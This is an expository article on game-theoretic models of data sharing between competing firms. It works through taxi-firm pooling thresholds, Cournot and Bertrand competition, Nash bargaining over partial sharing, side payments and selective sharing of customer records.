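# Coalition bargaining over data sharing: agreements between two firms and among many

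## Why competitors might share data, and how the choice is modelled

Under a data-sharing agreement, firms that compete for the same customers let each other use records they gathered separately. Economists and computer scientists study these agreements with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. With two firms, they ask whether both would gain from sharing and on what terms. With three or more, some firms can make a deal that leaves the others worse off, and the outcome then depends largely on which firms can deal with each other.

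Suppose two taxi firms in the same city each record where passengers called from, how long rides took and which streets were jammed, and use these records to train a model that schedules drivers. A model trained on both firms' records would schedule better, and both firms would waste less of their drivers' paid time. But they compete for the same passengers, and a firm that shares its records lowers its rival's costs. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) uses this example to introduce its model of the choice to share data, which most of what follows builds on.

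When there is a third firm, the first two can pool their records and leave it out. It then faces two stronger rivals with no better model of its own. It can ask to join them or try to win one of them away. Suppose firm A holds 100 units of data, firm B 80 and firm C 60, where a unit could be a thousand trips or a million.

### What makes data worth sharing, and risky to share

Data is non-rival, meaning that many can use it at once and giving away a copy does not remove the original. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast it with a kilogram of rice, which is gone once somebody eats it. If machines and buildings were like data, they write, every car worker could use the whole industry's equipment at the same time. So when A gives B its trip records, A's own scheduling gets no worse, and any loss to A comes through competition.

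Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* that exchanging data, unlike trading physical inputs, makes most sense between firms with similar needs. Two steelmakers need much the same inputs, but neither can use a tonne that the other has used, so each would do better to trade with a firm whose needs differ. Close competitors each have exactly the data the other could use, because they serve overlapping customers and solve nearly the same prediction problem. They are also the firms most likely to take customers from each other once their models improve.

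Although data is non-rival, it is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. Jones and Tonetti think large datasets may be easier to guard than ideas, because engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, whereas a firm can encrypt and monitor its driving records. Corrado, Haskel and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Data in Digital-Based Business Models*, list Amazon's product forecasts among the uses of data that firms keep to themselves, and credit histories and vehicle repair records among those that circulate across an industry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, treats excludability as a spectrum and notes that data is hard to control once it circulates. For example, a taxi firm that has shared last year's records will struggle to take them back, though it can refuse to send next year's.

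One reason a rival's better data hurts a firm is that an advantage in data can grow by itself. Mayer-Schönberger (2025), writing in the IMF's magazine, describes how Google trained its spellchecker on its own users' typing errors, at a scale no competitor could match. Better products bring more customers, who generate more data, and a firm without that data falls further behind.

Even without such a loop, a firm can lose customers to a rival with better data. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) study markets such as search engines and hotel recommendations, where price matters little and people go to whichever firm predicts best. They model a firm's profit as its market share (the chance that a customer visits) multiplied by its precision (the chance that the visitor then buys). Having more data raises both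 for a firm and lowers its rival's market share, but doesn't change the rival's precision. Jones and Tonetti conclude that firms afraid of being displaced may hoard data even when society would benefit greatly from its wider use.

### Three parts of the decision

Tsoy and Konstantinov split the problem into components that an analyst can replace independently. The market model describes what customers buy and how firms set their output or prices. The data impact model describes how extra data affects a firm's costs or the appeal of its product. The collaboration scheme sets out who may propose what to whom in the negotiation, and whether a firm can share part of its data or must share all of it. They suggest that sales or market-research staff could supply the market model, operations managers and data scientists could supply the data impact model, and a mediator could supply the rules of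 negotiation.

The firms first negotiate over whether to share data, then train their models, then compete. Each firm reasons backwards from the competition stage, working out the profit it would make under each possible agreement. It consents to share only if it expects to earn more by doing so.

Game theorists model the negotiation in two broad ways. In cooperative game theory, groups of players can sign binding agreements, and the analyst looks for agreements that no group would rather replace with one of its own. In non-cooperative game theory, each player makes its own moves, such as offering or refusing a deal, and the analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

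### From data to costs

Tsoy and Konstantinov write a firm's expected cost of supplying one more unit of its product, for a taxi firm one more kilometre, as

c(n) = a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of data the firm can use, a is its cost with a perfect model, and b/n^β is the extra cost from an imperfect model. The learning exponent β (0 < β ≤ 1) sets how fast this extra cost shrinks as n grows. A smaller β means a harder learning task.

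The taxi example shows where such a formula comes from. Suppose the time a kilometre takes varies around an average μ with variance 1, and the scheduler has to plan on a single estimate s. If s is too low, the firm must call in more drivers and pay them more; if it is too high, drivers sit idle. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the expected cost per kilometre is a + b(s − μ)². A firm that estimates μ by averaging n past rides has an expected squared error of 1/n, so its expected cost is a + b/n, which is the formula with β = 1. If A and B pool their data, both average over 180 observations, and their costs fall to a + b/180, from a + b/100 for A and a + b/80 for B.

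A β of 1 suits a firm that already understands its process and only has to estimate some numbers in it. For a firm that trains a classifier, a standard bound from statistical learning theory suggests β = 1/2, because the accuracy gap in the bound shrinks with the square root of n. Some business evidence supports this slower rate. Jones and Tonetti report a 2018 study by Bajari and colleagues of Amazon's sales forecasts, in which forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it. Forecasts for a category hardly improved as it grew to include more products, so the benefit of extra data depends on what the data is about.

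Doubling the data halves the excess cost when β is 1, but cuts it by only about 29 per cent when β is 1/2. On a hard task, even a firm with a lot of data still falls short of a good model, so two firms are more inclined to pool their data.

Data might improve the ride without changing the cost of providing it, for example by shortening the wait. The mathematics of this model would be the same, because a firm whose product is worth more to customers is equivalent to one that supplies more of it at the same cost.

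### From costs to profits

On the demand side, the price firm i can charge depends on how much everyone supplies:

p_i = 1 − q_i − γ × (sum of rivals' outputs)

where q_i is the firm's own output, in units that make 1 the highest price anyone would pay. Product similarity, γ, measures how readily customers swap one firm's product for another's. At γ = 0 the firms operate in separate markets. Near 1 they are close substitutes. At 0.8, an extra kilometre from a rival lowers firm i's price by 0.8 times as much as an extra kilometre of its own. (A negative γ describes products that people want together, and then a rival's improvement is welcome.) The model uses one γ for every pair of firms.

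Firms can compete over this demand in two ways. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to supply, and prices adjust until everything sells, roughly as when a taxi firm fixes its fleet size for the year. In Bertrand competition, each firm sets a price, and customers decide how much to buy. A taxi firm that changes its fares by the hour is closer to this case.

Price competition is usually harsher than quantity competition. A firm that cuts its price expects to win many of its rivals' customers because it takes their prices as fixed, whereas a firm that expands output takes its rivals' output as fixed and can sell the extra only by pushing the price down. Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, showed that two sellers of substitutes, given the choice, would both rather commit to quantities than to prices. However, a firm with a large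 cost advantage over a rival selling a nearly identical product can earn more under price competition, and better data is one source of such an advantage.

The running example uses Cournot competition. Firm i's profit is (p_i − c_i) × q_i, and its best output, given what the rivals supply, is

q_i = (1 − c_i − γ × sum of rivals' outputs) / 2

Solving these equations for all m firms together gives the equilibrium:

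q_i = [2 − γ − (2 + γ(m − 2)) × c_i + γ × (sum of rivals' costs)] / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))]

profit_i = q_i²

Profit is the square of output because, at the best output, the margin p_i − c_i happens to equal q_i.

With three firms and γ = 0.8, a firm's own cost counts against it with weight 2.8, and each rival's cost counts in its favour with weight 0.8. If all three costs fall by a cent, the net effect is 2.8 − 1.6 = 1.2 in every firm's favour, so an equal cost reduction benefits every firm in this model. But pooling does not reduce costs equally, because C goes from 60 units of data to 240 and A only from 100 to 240.

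That result for equal cost reductions is specific to this market model. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, also assume Cournot competition, but for robots and other machines that learn from use. Their firms are identical, run at full capacity and cannot scrap installed capacity. Pooling data makes every machine more productive, so industry output rises and the price falls. The private gain from pooling shrinks as competition intensifies and can become negative.

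Under Bertrand competition Tsoy and Konstantinov get a similar expression, the square of the firm's margin times a constant that depends on γ and m. (They print m + 2 in that constant where their own demand equation gives m − 2. The slip affects no comparison between sharing arrangements, since the constant is the same in all of them.)

### The payoff index

Put the cost formula into the Cournot result and the terms in a collect into (2 − γ)(1 − a), which is the same for every firm under every arrangement. What is left is b times a quantity that depends only on who can use how much data. Multiplied by 1000 to make it readable, that quantity is the payoff index:

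index_i = 1000 × [ −(2 + γ(m − 2))/N_i^β + γ × (sum over rivals of 1/N_j^β) ]

N_i is all the data firm i can use, including its own and whatever others have given it. A firm's profit rises whenever its index rises, so we can tell which of two sharing arrangements a firm prefers by comparing its index under each. Measuring data in different units multiplies every index by the same number and does not change the ranking.

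Take β = 1 and γ = 0.8, the latter being Tsoy and Konstantinov's default in their simulations. If nobody shares, A's index is

1000 × [ −2.8/100 + 0.8 × (1/80 + 1/60) ] = −28 + 23.3 = −4.7

The same sum gives −13.7 for B and −28.7 for C. An index of zero represents the profit a firm would make if all three had perfect models, so a negative index means a lower profit than that, not a loss. A's index is already close to zero because its rivals' models are worse than its own. New data for A moves the −28 closer to zero, and new data for B or C reduces the 23.3.

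The index gives an exact ranking for a single firm, but adding indices across firms to see whether a group gains as a whole is only a close approximation. Profit is a square, so a point of index is worth slightly more to a firm that already produces more. The difference is negligible when b is small relative to 1 − a. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, for example, a point is worth only about 0.4 per cent more to A than to C. However, the sums are most accurate where data matters least. With these values, A's profit is less than one per cent above C's. In a market where data decides which firms survive, the full profit formula would be needed.

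### What the model assumes

Tsoy and Konstantinov make several simplifications to isolate the effect of competition. They treat all the data as the same kind, as if every firm drew its trips at random from the same city. Real firms may cover different districts, which makes a partner's records worth less. In an extension of the taxi example with two firms, they let average ride times differ between the firms, and the savings from pooling shrank towards zero as the difference grew. The savings shrank in the same proportion for both firms, so the difference changed how much was at stake but not whether a firm should share. In the payoff index, a, b and β are also the same for every firm, which rules out one firm having much better engineers.

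The firms know how much data the others hold. This is a strong assumption, since a firm may do better by declaring less than it has. Colin-Mourre and colleagues drop this assumption and design a sharing contract in which firms do not gain by under-declaring.

The bargaining model includes no legal limits on sharing and no training costs. Limits are fairly easy to add. If only some passengers have consented to the transfer of their records, the firm can offer only those records. With training costs, firms that train a large model together would also have to negotiate whether to split the bill equally or in proportion to the data each one holds.

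## When two firms will pool all their data

Suppose two firms have a market to themselves and must either pool all their data or share none. Each compares its expected profit under the two options, and they pool only if both expect to earn more by pooling. Tsoy and Konstantinov begin with this case because it is the simplest negotiation that includes the whole dilemma of sharing data, which improves a firm's own model but also its rival's.

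### The pooling condition

With two firms, the Cournot formula makes firm i's output proportional to

2 − γ − 2c_i + γc_j

Its own cost counts against it with weight 2, and its rival's cost counts in its favour with weight γ. Pooling brings both costs down to c(n), where n is now the two firms' combined data. Firm i therefore gains from pooling if

2 × (c_i − c(n)) > γ × (c_j − c(n))

When we put in the cost formula a + b/n^β, a and b cancel, which leaves

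2 × (1/n_i^β − 1/n^β) > γ × (1/n_j^β − 1/n^β)

The left side is firm i's gain from its own lower cost, and the right side is its loss from its rival's lower cost. Firm i therefore agrees if its own cost saving is more than γ/2 of its rival's, which is 40 per cent at γ = 0.8. Under Bertrand competition the required fraction is γ/(2 − γ²), or 59 per cent at the same γ, because a rival with lower costs does more damage when firms compete on price.

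The firm with less data always saves more by pooling than the firm with more. Since the required fraction is below 100 per cent for any γ below 1, the firm with less data always agrees, so whether the two firms pool depends on the other firm.

If the partner brings almost no data, the larger firm saves almost nothing while the partner saves a great deal. As the partner's share of the combined data grows, the gap narrows, and at some point the larger firm's saving passes the required fraction. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that a firm gains from pooling if and only if its partner's share of the combined data exceeds a single threshold, which does not depend on the total amount of data.

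The threshold rises as the products become more similar (higher γ), because a rival's improvement hurts a firm more when customers switch easily. One sentence in the paper's discussion states that the threshold falls as γ increases, but the theorem and its proof show the opposite. When γ is zero or negative, there is no threshold and the firms always pool their data.

It also rises with β, so firms are more willing to pool on hard tasks, where even the firm with more data can still save a lot.

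### The three firms in pairs

When β = 1, firm i's saving is proportional to n_j/n_i and its partner's to n_i/n_j, so the Cournot condition becomes

(n_j/n_i)² > γ/2

Two firms will pool all their data only if the smaller dataset is more than √(γ/2) times the size of the larger one. Under Bertrand competition, the threshold is √(γ/(2 − γ²)). At γ = 0.8, these thresholds are 63 per cent and 77 per cent.

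The table applies them to each pair from the running example, as if the third firm did not exist. The payoff indices are for Cournot competition.

| Pair | Smaller dataset relative to larger | Larger firm's index, without and with pooling | Smaller firm's index, without and with pooling | Pool under Cournot? | Pool under Bertrand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100) and B (80) | 80% | −10.0, −6.7 | −17.0, −6.7 | Yes | Yes |
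| B (80) and C (60) | 75% | −11.7, −8.6 | −23.3, −8.6 | Yes | No |
| A (100) and C (60) | 60% | −6.7, −7.5 | −25.3, −7.5 | No | No |

A refuses to pool with C because pooling would lower A's index slightly, by 0.8. It would raise C's by 17.8, so the two firms could still agree to a deal in which A shares only part of its data. A third competitor would also change how pooling affects A and C.

Whether A and C pool their data also depends on the task. With β = 1, A's cost saving is 36 per cent of C's, just short of the 40 per cent required for pooling. With β = 1/2, it is 42 per cent, so A and C pool.

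However, β matters less than γ. At γ = 0.8, lowering β from 1 to 1/2 reduces the Cournot threshold from 63 to 58 per cent, and even as β approaches zero it falls only to 53. Raising γ from 0 to nearly 1, with β at 1, moves the threshold from 0 to 71 per cent under Cournot competition and to 100 per cent under Bertrand. Two firms that compete on price with nearly identical products will therefore pool only if their datasets are almost the same size. To predict whether two firms will pool, it is probably better to look at how they compete before looking at their learning curves.

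### Changing the assumptions

Tsoy and Konstantinov test the result in several appendices, one of which lets the taxi firms' average ride times differ. The condition for β = 1 stays the same, but pooling saves less. If the firms' true averages have a variance of only 0.01, against 1 for individual ride times, pooling saves A and B just 53 per cent of what it would if their averages were identical. Two firms could therefore meet the condition and still not pool their data, if lawyers and engineers cost more than the deal is worth.

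The firms may also differ in skill. If each has its own a, b and β, firm i still compares twice its own cost saving with γ times its partner's. A firm is then keener to pool when its own model is bad, because it has more to gain, and when its partner's model is already good, because the partner has less to gain. In the case of A and C, with β = 1, A would agree to pool if C's b were a little more than 10 per cent below A's, because C would then lose less from having few data and pooling would help it less.

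Another appendix lets each extra kilometre cost more than the last, as it might if drivers have to work overtime. A rival with a better model then can't expand as cheaply, so pooling becomes easier. With perfect substitutes and β = 1, the threshold falls from 71 per cent to 58 if marginal cost rises as steeply with output as the price falls. (The appendix prints a factor of 2 + k in this criterion, where k is the slope of marginal cost. The outputs it derives imply 1 + k. The direction of the effect is the same.)

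Changing the demand function does much more damage. Suppose customers spend a fixed share of their income on the two firms' products, which are perfect substitutes. Call the total they spend R. Firm i's profit is then

R / (1 + c_i/c_j)²

Lower costs don't increase total spending in this market, and each firm's profit depends only on the ratio of its cost to its rival's. The firm with more data starts with a ratio below 1, and pooling raises it to 1 by making the costs equal. That firm therefore always refuses to pool, however close its rival is in size. The smaller firm couldn't pay it to agree, because equal costs also reduce the two firms' joint profit.

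In Tong and Manea's model of machines that learn from use, the benchmark case gives each fleet a fixed size. Whether firms gain from pooling in that case depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If elasticity is above 1 over the range of extra output that pooling brings, the firms gain because industry revenue rises. If it is below 1, they lose because the price falls by more than output grows. Fixed spending is the boundary between the two, with an elasticity of exactly 1.

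Tong and Manea also solved a fuller version of the model numerically, in which firms choose their fleets. In a market with price-sensitive buyers, the gain from pooling stayed positive and rose slightly as the number of competitors grew. In a market where extra output sharply lowers the price, the gain was negative throughout.

The 63 per cent threshold is therefore specific to one demand curve. For real taxi firms, the threshold would depend heavily on whether cheaper rides attract many new passengers or mostly reduce what existing passengers pay.

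Firms may compete on prediction instead of cost. In the model of Colin-Mourre and colleagues, customers go to whichever firm predicts best, and full pooling gives the firms the highest possible joint profit. The larger firm may still refuse. Suppose A sells to 50 per cent of its visitors and C to 40 per cent, and customers divide between the firms in proportion to those rates. A then gets 56 per cent of the customers. Pooling would cut that share to half, so A gains only if the pooled model lets it sell to more than 56 per cent of its visitors. Colin-Mourre and colleagues think full pooling is very unlikely in practice, because competitors could use a firm's data to take market share from it.

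Their test on Expedia hotel bookings supports two of the patterns above, although it uses a contract for partial sharing. The gains were larger when firms started with datasets of similar size. They were also larger when the model had to pick the right group of hotels on its first guess, which is harder than picking it within three or five guesses.

### Whether society gains from pooling

A data pool that firms favor may not benefit everyone else. Tsoy and Konstantinov study two Cournot competitors and measure welfare as the consumers' benefit plus the firms' profits. They show that pooling raises welfare if the firms' unit costs before pooling differ by at most γ/6. At γ = 0.8, this limit is about 0.13, where 1 is the highest price anyone would pay.

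The limit exists because a small improvement in a high-cost firm can lower welfare by shifting sales away from a rival with lower costs. Pooling is a larger improvement, because it brings the weaker firm level with the stronger one and then makes both better.

The result holds in the model even without the limit. If the stronger firm's cost is held fixed, welfare is a U-shaped function of the weaker firm's cost. Welfare is higher when the two costs are equal than when the weaker firm is about to leave the market, so equal costs also give higher welfare than any cost in between. Pooling therefore raises welfare whenever the firms sell substitutes and both were selling beforehand.

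A refuses to pool its data with C, even though pooling would help C and the two firms' customers more than it would hurt A. A has no reason to consider those gains, so firms in this model share less data than would be best for firms and customers overall.

### Giving data away to a larger rival

In the models so far, a firm shares data to get data back, because giving it away for nothing would only strengthen its rival. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* (Bhargava, Dubus and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a firm gains by giving its data away.

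In one model, a specialist sells in a single market, say smartwatches, and a generalist has a monopoly in another, say online search. The generalist then enters the watch market with its own watch. Search data can help improve watches, and watch data can help improve search. The specialist has to decide whether to share its watch data with the generalist.

Let q_H be the generalist's sales in its home market, q_G its sales of watches, and q_S the specialist's sales of watches. Each sale produces one unit of data. The prices are

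home product: k + v_H + θ(q_G + s) − 2q_H

generalist's watch: k + v_G + θq_H − 2(q_G + q_S)

specialist's watch: k + v_S − 2(q_G + q_S)

Here k is the basic quality of every product, and s equals q_S if the specialist shares its data and zero if it doesn't. Each v is an improvement in quality that a firm buys at a cost of v²/2. The strength of the link between the markets, θ, is the amount that a unit of data from one market adds to what customers will pay in the other. The specialist decides whether to share, then both firms invest in quality, and then both choose how much to sell.

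If investments were fixed, sharing would hurt the specialist. Its data would improve the generalist's home product, so the generalist would sell more of that product and collect more data from it, which would improve the generalist's watch.

But the firms do change their investments. Once the generalist receives the specialist's data, it has a stake in the specialist's sales. If it invests heavily in its own watch, the specialist sells fewer watches, less data flows to the home market, and the home product gets worse. The generalist therefore invests less in its watch and sells fewer, and the specialist responds by investing more and selling more.

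In the model with θ = 0.2, sharing would reduce the specialist's profit by about 1 per cent if investments stayed fixed. When both firms adjust their investments, the specialist's sales rise by about 6 per cent and its profit by about 12 per cent. The generalist sells almost 3 per cent fewer watches, but its total profit rises by almost 3 per cent because it earns more at home.

Watch buyers lose because the specialist's extra sales don't fully replace the ones the generalist gives up, so total sales fall slightly and competition is weaker. Customers in the home market gain if the link is weak but lose if θ is above about 0.31. In the earlier model, A refused a pool that would have benefited society, whereas here the two firms agree to a deal that leaves some or all of their customers worse off.

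Bhargava and colleagues offer Mobvoi as a possible real example. Its TicWatch Pro 5 competes with Google's watches, and buyers have to let Google access their data to use it. The example is ambiguous because Mobvoi also gets to use Google's servers, which could be reason enough for it to share the data.

This result holds only if the specialist commits to sharing before the firms invest, because sharing afterwards cannot change what the generalist spends. There must also be something worth investing in. If watches can't be improved much, the generalist has little investment to hold back, and sharing may not be profitable. Finally, any direct costs of sharing must be smaller than the gain.

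How the generalist uses the data also matters. In the main model, the specialist's data improves only the home product, whereas a taxi firm's records improve the service that competes with its own. In an extension in the journal version, the generalist can also use the shared data to improve its watch. The specialist then still shares it for free, but only if the data is valuable enough across markets. So the model doesn't really contradict the pooling condition for taxi firms, because it describes a different use of the data.

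Within those limits, the result still holds if the firms compete on price, if data from one market is more useful than data from the other, or if the specialist faces two generalists instead of one. If the specialist can choose how much data to share, it shares everything. These results assume that θ is fairly small, below about 0.35 in the main model, so that the equations have a sensible solution in which both firms sell watches.

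The model's biggest omission is probably time, because the firms share, invest and compete only once. Bhargava and colleagues point out that if the watch market became more lucrative, the generalist might want all of it, and could then use the specialist's data to help drive the specialist out.

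## Bargaining over how much data to share

A refuses to pool all its data with C, but if it can share just some of the data, many possible deals would leave both firms better off. The firms then have to agree on one of these deals, with A wanting to share less and C wanting to get more.

Tsoy and Konstantinov study partial data sharing between two firms under Cournot competition. Each firm gives its rival some fraction of its data, from none to all, and neither firm pays the other.

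Suppose C gives A all 60 of its units. That adds 7.5 points to A's index and takes 3 from C's. Let u be the reduction in C's excess cost that A's data brings about, on the same scale as the index. Each point of u is worth 2 points to C and costs A 0.8, so

A's gain = 7.5 − 0.8u

C's gain = 2u − 3

If A gives C x units, u = 1000 × (1/60 − 1/(60 + x)).

C is better off than with no deal once u passes 1.5, which takes about 6 of A's 100 units of data. A is better off until u reaches about 9.4, when it has given 77 units. Both firms therefore prefer any deal in which A gives between 6 and 77 per cent of its data to no deal. At the low end A gets the whole benefit, 6.3 points, and at the high end C gets the whole benefit, 15.8 points.

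### The Nash bargaining solution

Tsoy and Konstantinov use the Nash bargaining solution, from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), to predict where in this range the firms settle. The solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail. Here, the disagreement point is the profit each firm makes without sharing. The product is zero if either firm gains nothing, so the solution is never at either end of the range, but the two gains don't have to be equal.

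Nash did not start from the product. The starting point was a set of conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable agreement should meet:

- Pareto optimality: no other available deal would make both parties better off.
- Symmetry: if the parties' situations are identical, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's gains in different units doesn't change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the parties still choose it.

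Only the product rule meets all four axioms. To prove this, Nash rescales the gains so that the deal with the largest product gives each party 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a deal and the largest-product deal would have a larger product. Nash then adds imaginary deals to make the set symmetric, while keeping the sum of the gains in every deal at or below 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality select the deal that gives each party 1 from this larger set. By the fourth axiom, that deal is still selected when the imaginary deals are removed.

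That fourth axiom is the most disputed. Nash defended it by arguing that if two people would settle on a certain deal when every deal is available, they should also be willing to promise in advance to ignore some of the others. But an option can strengthen a party's claim even if nobody takes it up. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces the disputed axiom with the requirement that a party should not lose when the available deals expand in its favour, and shows that the new set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. This solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for.

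For A and C, the two rules give the same deal, because the firms' gains trade off at a constant rate over the whole range and both rules give the midpoint. For A and B, they give different deals. B would like to bargain for more than 100 units, but A has no more to give. This limit does not affect the deal under Nash's rule, because that deal, in which A gives 85 per cent of its data, lies within the limit. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the limit leaves B with less because it lowers the most B could have hoped for, and A gives only 60 per cent.

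Nash's rule can also be supported by a model of the bargaining process rather than by axioms. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) let the parties take turns making offers. In one version the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because talks might break down. Each version has a single equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

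The analyst still has to choose the right disagreement point. If the parties are impatient, it is what they earn while they negotiate. If they fear a breakdown, it is what they would earn after one. These are probably the same for two taxi firms with nobody else to deal with, but they can differ when there is a third firm in the market, because C might turn to B if talks with A fail.

Nash also assumed that neither party can affect the other without its consent, which is untrue of competitors. A could threaten to cut its fares if C rejects its terms. Tsoy and Konstantinov leave out such threats and assume that the firms compete as before if talks fail.

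### How much the larger firm gives

Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that under Nash's rule the smaller firm gives all its data. If neither firm were giving everything, both could gain by each giving a little more in the right proportions. So at least one firm must give all its data, and the smaller one reaches that limit first.

The larger firm gives only a fraction, which depends on r, the smaller dataset divided by the larger. When β = 1, the fraction is

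λ = r × [1 / (1 − k × r²/(1 + r)) − 1], where k = (4 + γ²)/(4γ)

If this would require more data than the larger firm has, it gives everything too. The formula is an approximation that works when b is small relative to 1 − a. (The theorem gives the condition as b < 5(1 − a), but its proof needs 5b < 1 − a.)

For A and C, r is 0.6 and k is 1.45, so A gives about 29 per cent of its data. The gain formulas give the same answer. Each point of u adds 2 points to C's gain and subtracts 0.8 from A's, so the product of their gains is largest when C's gain is 2/0.8 = 2.5 times A's. That happens at u = 5.4, where A gains about 3.2 points and C about 7.9.

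The table compares the bargained deal with full pooling for each pair, again as if the third firm did not exist.

| Pair | Share of its data the larger firm gives | Larger firm's gain, bargained and with full pooling | Smaller firm's gain, bargained and with full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (100) and B (80) | 85% | 3.7, 3.3 | 9.3, 10.3 |
| B (80) and C (60) | 65% | 4.5, 3.1 | 11.3, 14.8 |
| A (100) and C (60) | 29% | 3.2, −0.8 | 7.9, 17.8 |

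Partial sharing makes a deal possible between A and C, but it also shrinks the other two deals. A and B would pool all their data if they could only accept or reject full pooling. When A can offer less, it does, and the two firms' total gain falls from 13.7 points to 13.1. A smaller firm whose rival would agree to full pooling is therefore better off if partial deals are not allowed.

The fraction shrinks quickly as the gap in size grows. If C had 30 units instead of 60, it would give all 30 and receive 3.3. With 10 units, it would receive about 0.13. For very unequal firms the fraction is roughly k × r³, or k × r^(β+2) for other values of β, so a small firm gets almost nothing in return for all its data. According to the model, the small firm still gains slightly from such a deal, but in practice its legal fees would probably exceed the value of the data it received.

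The larger firm shares more of its data when the market is less competitive or the learning task is harder. Lowering γ from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the share that A gives C from 29 to 55 per cent, while lowering β from 1 to 1/2 instead raises it to 43 per cent.

### Paying in data or in money

In the bargained deal, A shares some of its data with C and withholds the other 71 units. Withholding them in effect takes the place of a payment from C for the data A shares. This is inefficient, because C loses 2.5 points for every point A protects by withholding data.

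C could instead make a side payment, which is money passed between firms as part of a sharing agreement. Assume that a point of index is worth the same money to both firms, which is nearly true when b is small. If they pool everything, A loses 0.8 points and C gains 17.8, a total gain of 17. C then pays A the equivalent of about 9.3 points, leaving each firm 8.5 points ahead. Compensating A with data instead of money gives the two firms a total gain of only 11 points, about a third less.

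Nash's original paper has a similar example, in which Bill and Jack barter their belongings. In the deal with the largest product of their gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, and the total gain is 17. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at only 1, so Bill gives it up only to compensate Jack. If they could use money, Bill would keep the ball and the total gain would be 18. Nash showed that parties who can pay each other should choose the deal with the largest total gain and split that gain equally.

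Allowing payments in money doesn't help every firm, though. An equal split of the gain from full pooling would give A and B 6.8 points each, but B gets 9.3 when the firms can exchange only data. Under Nash's rule, B would therefore prefer to bargain without payments, and so would C when it bargains with B.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues find a similar pattern of partial sharing in a model where firms compete on prediction. They show that whenever no firm has all the data, some further exchange would make every firm better off. Their proposed contract raises all firms' profits by the same percentage. The largest firm receives all the data, and each other firm receives just enough to keep the ratio of its precision to the largest firm's unchanged.

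In the earlier example, A sells to 50 per cent of its visitors and C to 40 per cent. If a model trained on all the data would let a firm sell to 55 per cent, A would not quite gain from full pooling. Under the contract, A's rate rises to 55 per cent, while C receives only enough data to reach 44 per cent. Customers divide between the firms as before, and each firm's profit rises by 10 per cent. In simulations with Expedia bookings, the contract raised profits by 8 to 68 per cent.

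This contract also gives up some of the joint gain from full pooling. In the example it captures just under half of that gain, because C's model is deliberately made worse than it could be.

### Choosing which records to share

Withholding data is wasteful in these models because more data always raises the firms' joint profit. But full sharing can reduce joint profit when firms use data to set a personal price for each customer, as *Selling Data to a Competitor* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows.

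In the model, customers are located along a line with one firm at each end. A customer pays a travel cost that grows with distance, up to t for the whole line. One firm knows where every customer is and can tailor its prices, while the other has to charge everyone the same price unless it buys data. With customers spread evenly and no sharing, the informed firm earns 9t/16 and its rival earns t/8. If the informed firm shares everything, both firms can tailor their prices, so they compete harder for each customer and each earns t/4. Total profit falls from about 0.69t to 0.5t, so no payment between the firms could make both willing to agree to full sharing.

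Both firms can gain from a smaller sale. Some customers live closer to the uninformed firm but buy from the informed one, because the uninformed firm's single price is too high for them. Suppose the informed firm sells data on the customers between a quarter and three-eighths of the way along the line, measured from its rival. The informed firm loses t/64 in profit and the rival gains 3t/64, so any price for the data between those amounts benefits both. No customer is worse off, and most of the customers whose data is sold pay less in total, including travel.

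The firms can do even better at their customers' expense. If the informed firm shares data on everyone in its rival's half of the line, the rival can tailor prices to all the customers it is going to win. It then sells nothing at the single price it offers everyone else, so it loses nothing by raising that price. If the price is very high, the other customers have no real alternative, and the informed firm can charge them everything the product is worth to them. Both firms can gain from this arrangement even if the data is free, but it depends on the rival choosing a high price when a lower one would earn it just as much. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz suggest letting firms share data only on customers who opt in, and show that in one equilibrium the firms then choose the sale that harms no one.

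The best records to share also depend on who else is in the market. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2020) studies two small retailers that recommend products to customers, with and without a dominant rival that always knows what each customer wants.

In their introductory example, each customer may have either, both or neither of two traits. Customers with exactly one trait want product Y, and the rest want product X. The first retailer sees only the first trait, and the second retailer sees only the second. Customers buy from a retailer that offers the product they want, choosing at random if more than one does.

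Suppose that out of 100 customers, 55 have neither trait, 26 have only the second, 14 have only the first and 5 have both. Each retailer does best by offering Y to customers in whom it sees a trait and X to the rest. Both retailers then offer the right product to the 55, and exactly one of them does so for each of the 26 and the 14. Both offer the wrong product to the 5, who buy nothing unless a dominant rival serves them.

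The retailers could use a mediator, a trusted third party that sees both firms' data and decides what to pass on. It could share everything, or tell the firms only when a customer has both traits. The table shows the expected sales.

| Arrangement | First retailer | Second retailer | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dominant rival, no sharing | 41.5 | 53.5 | 95 |
| No dominant rival, only the 5 revealed | 44 | 56 | 100 |
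| No dominant rival, full sharing | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Dominant rival, no sharing | 25.3 | 31.3 | 56.7 |
| Dominant rival, only the 5 revealed | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Dominant rival, full sharing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

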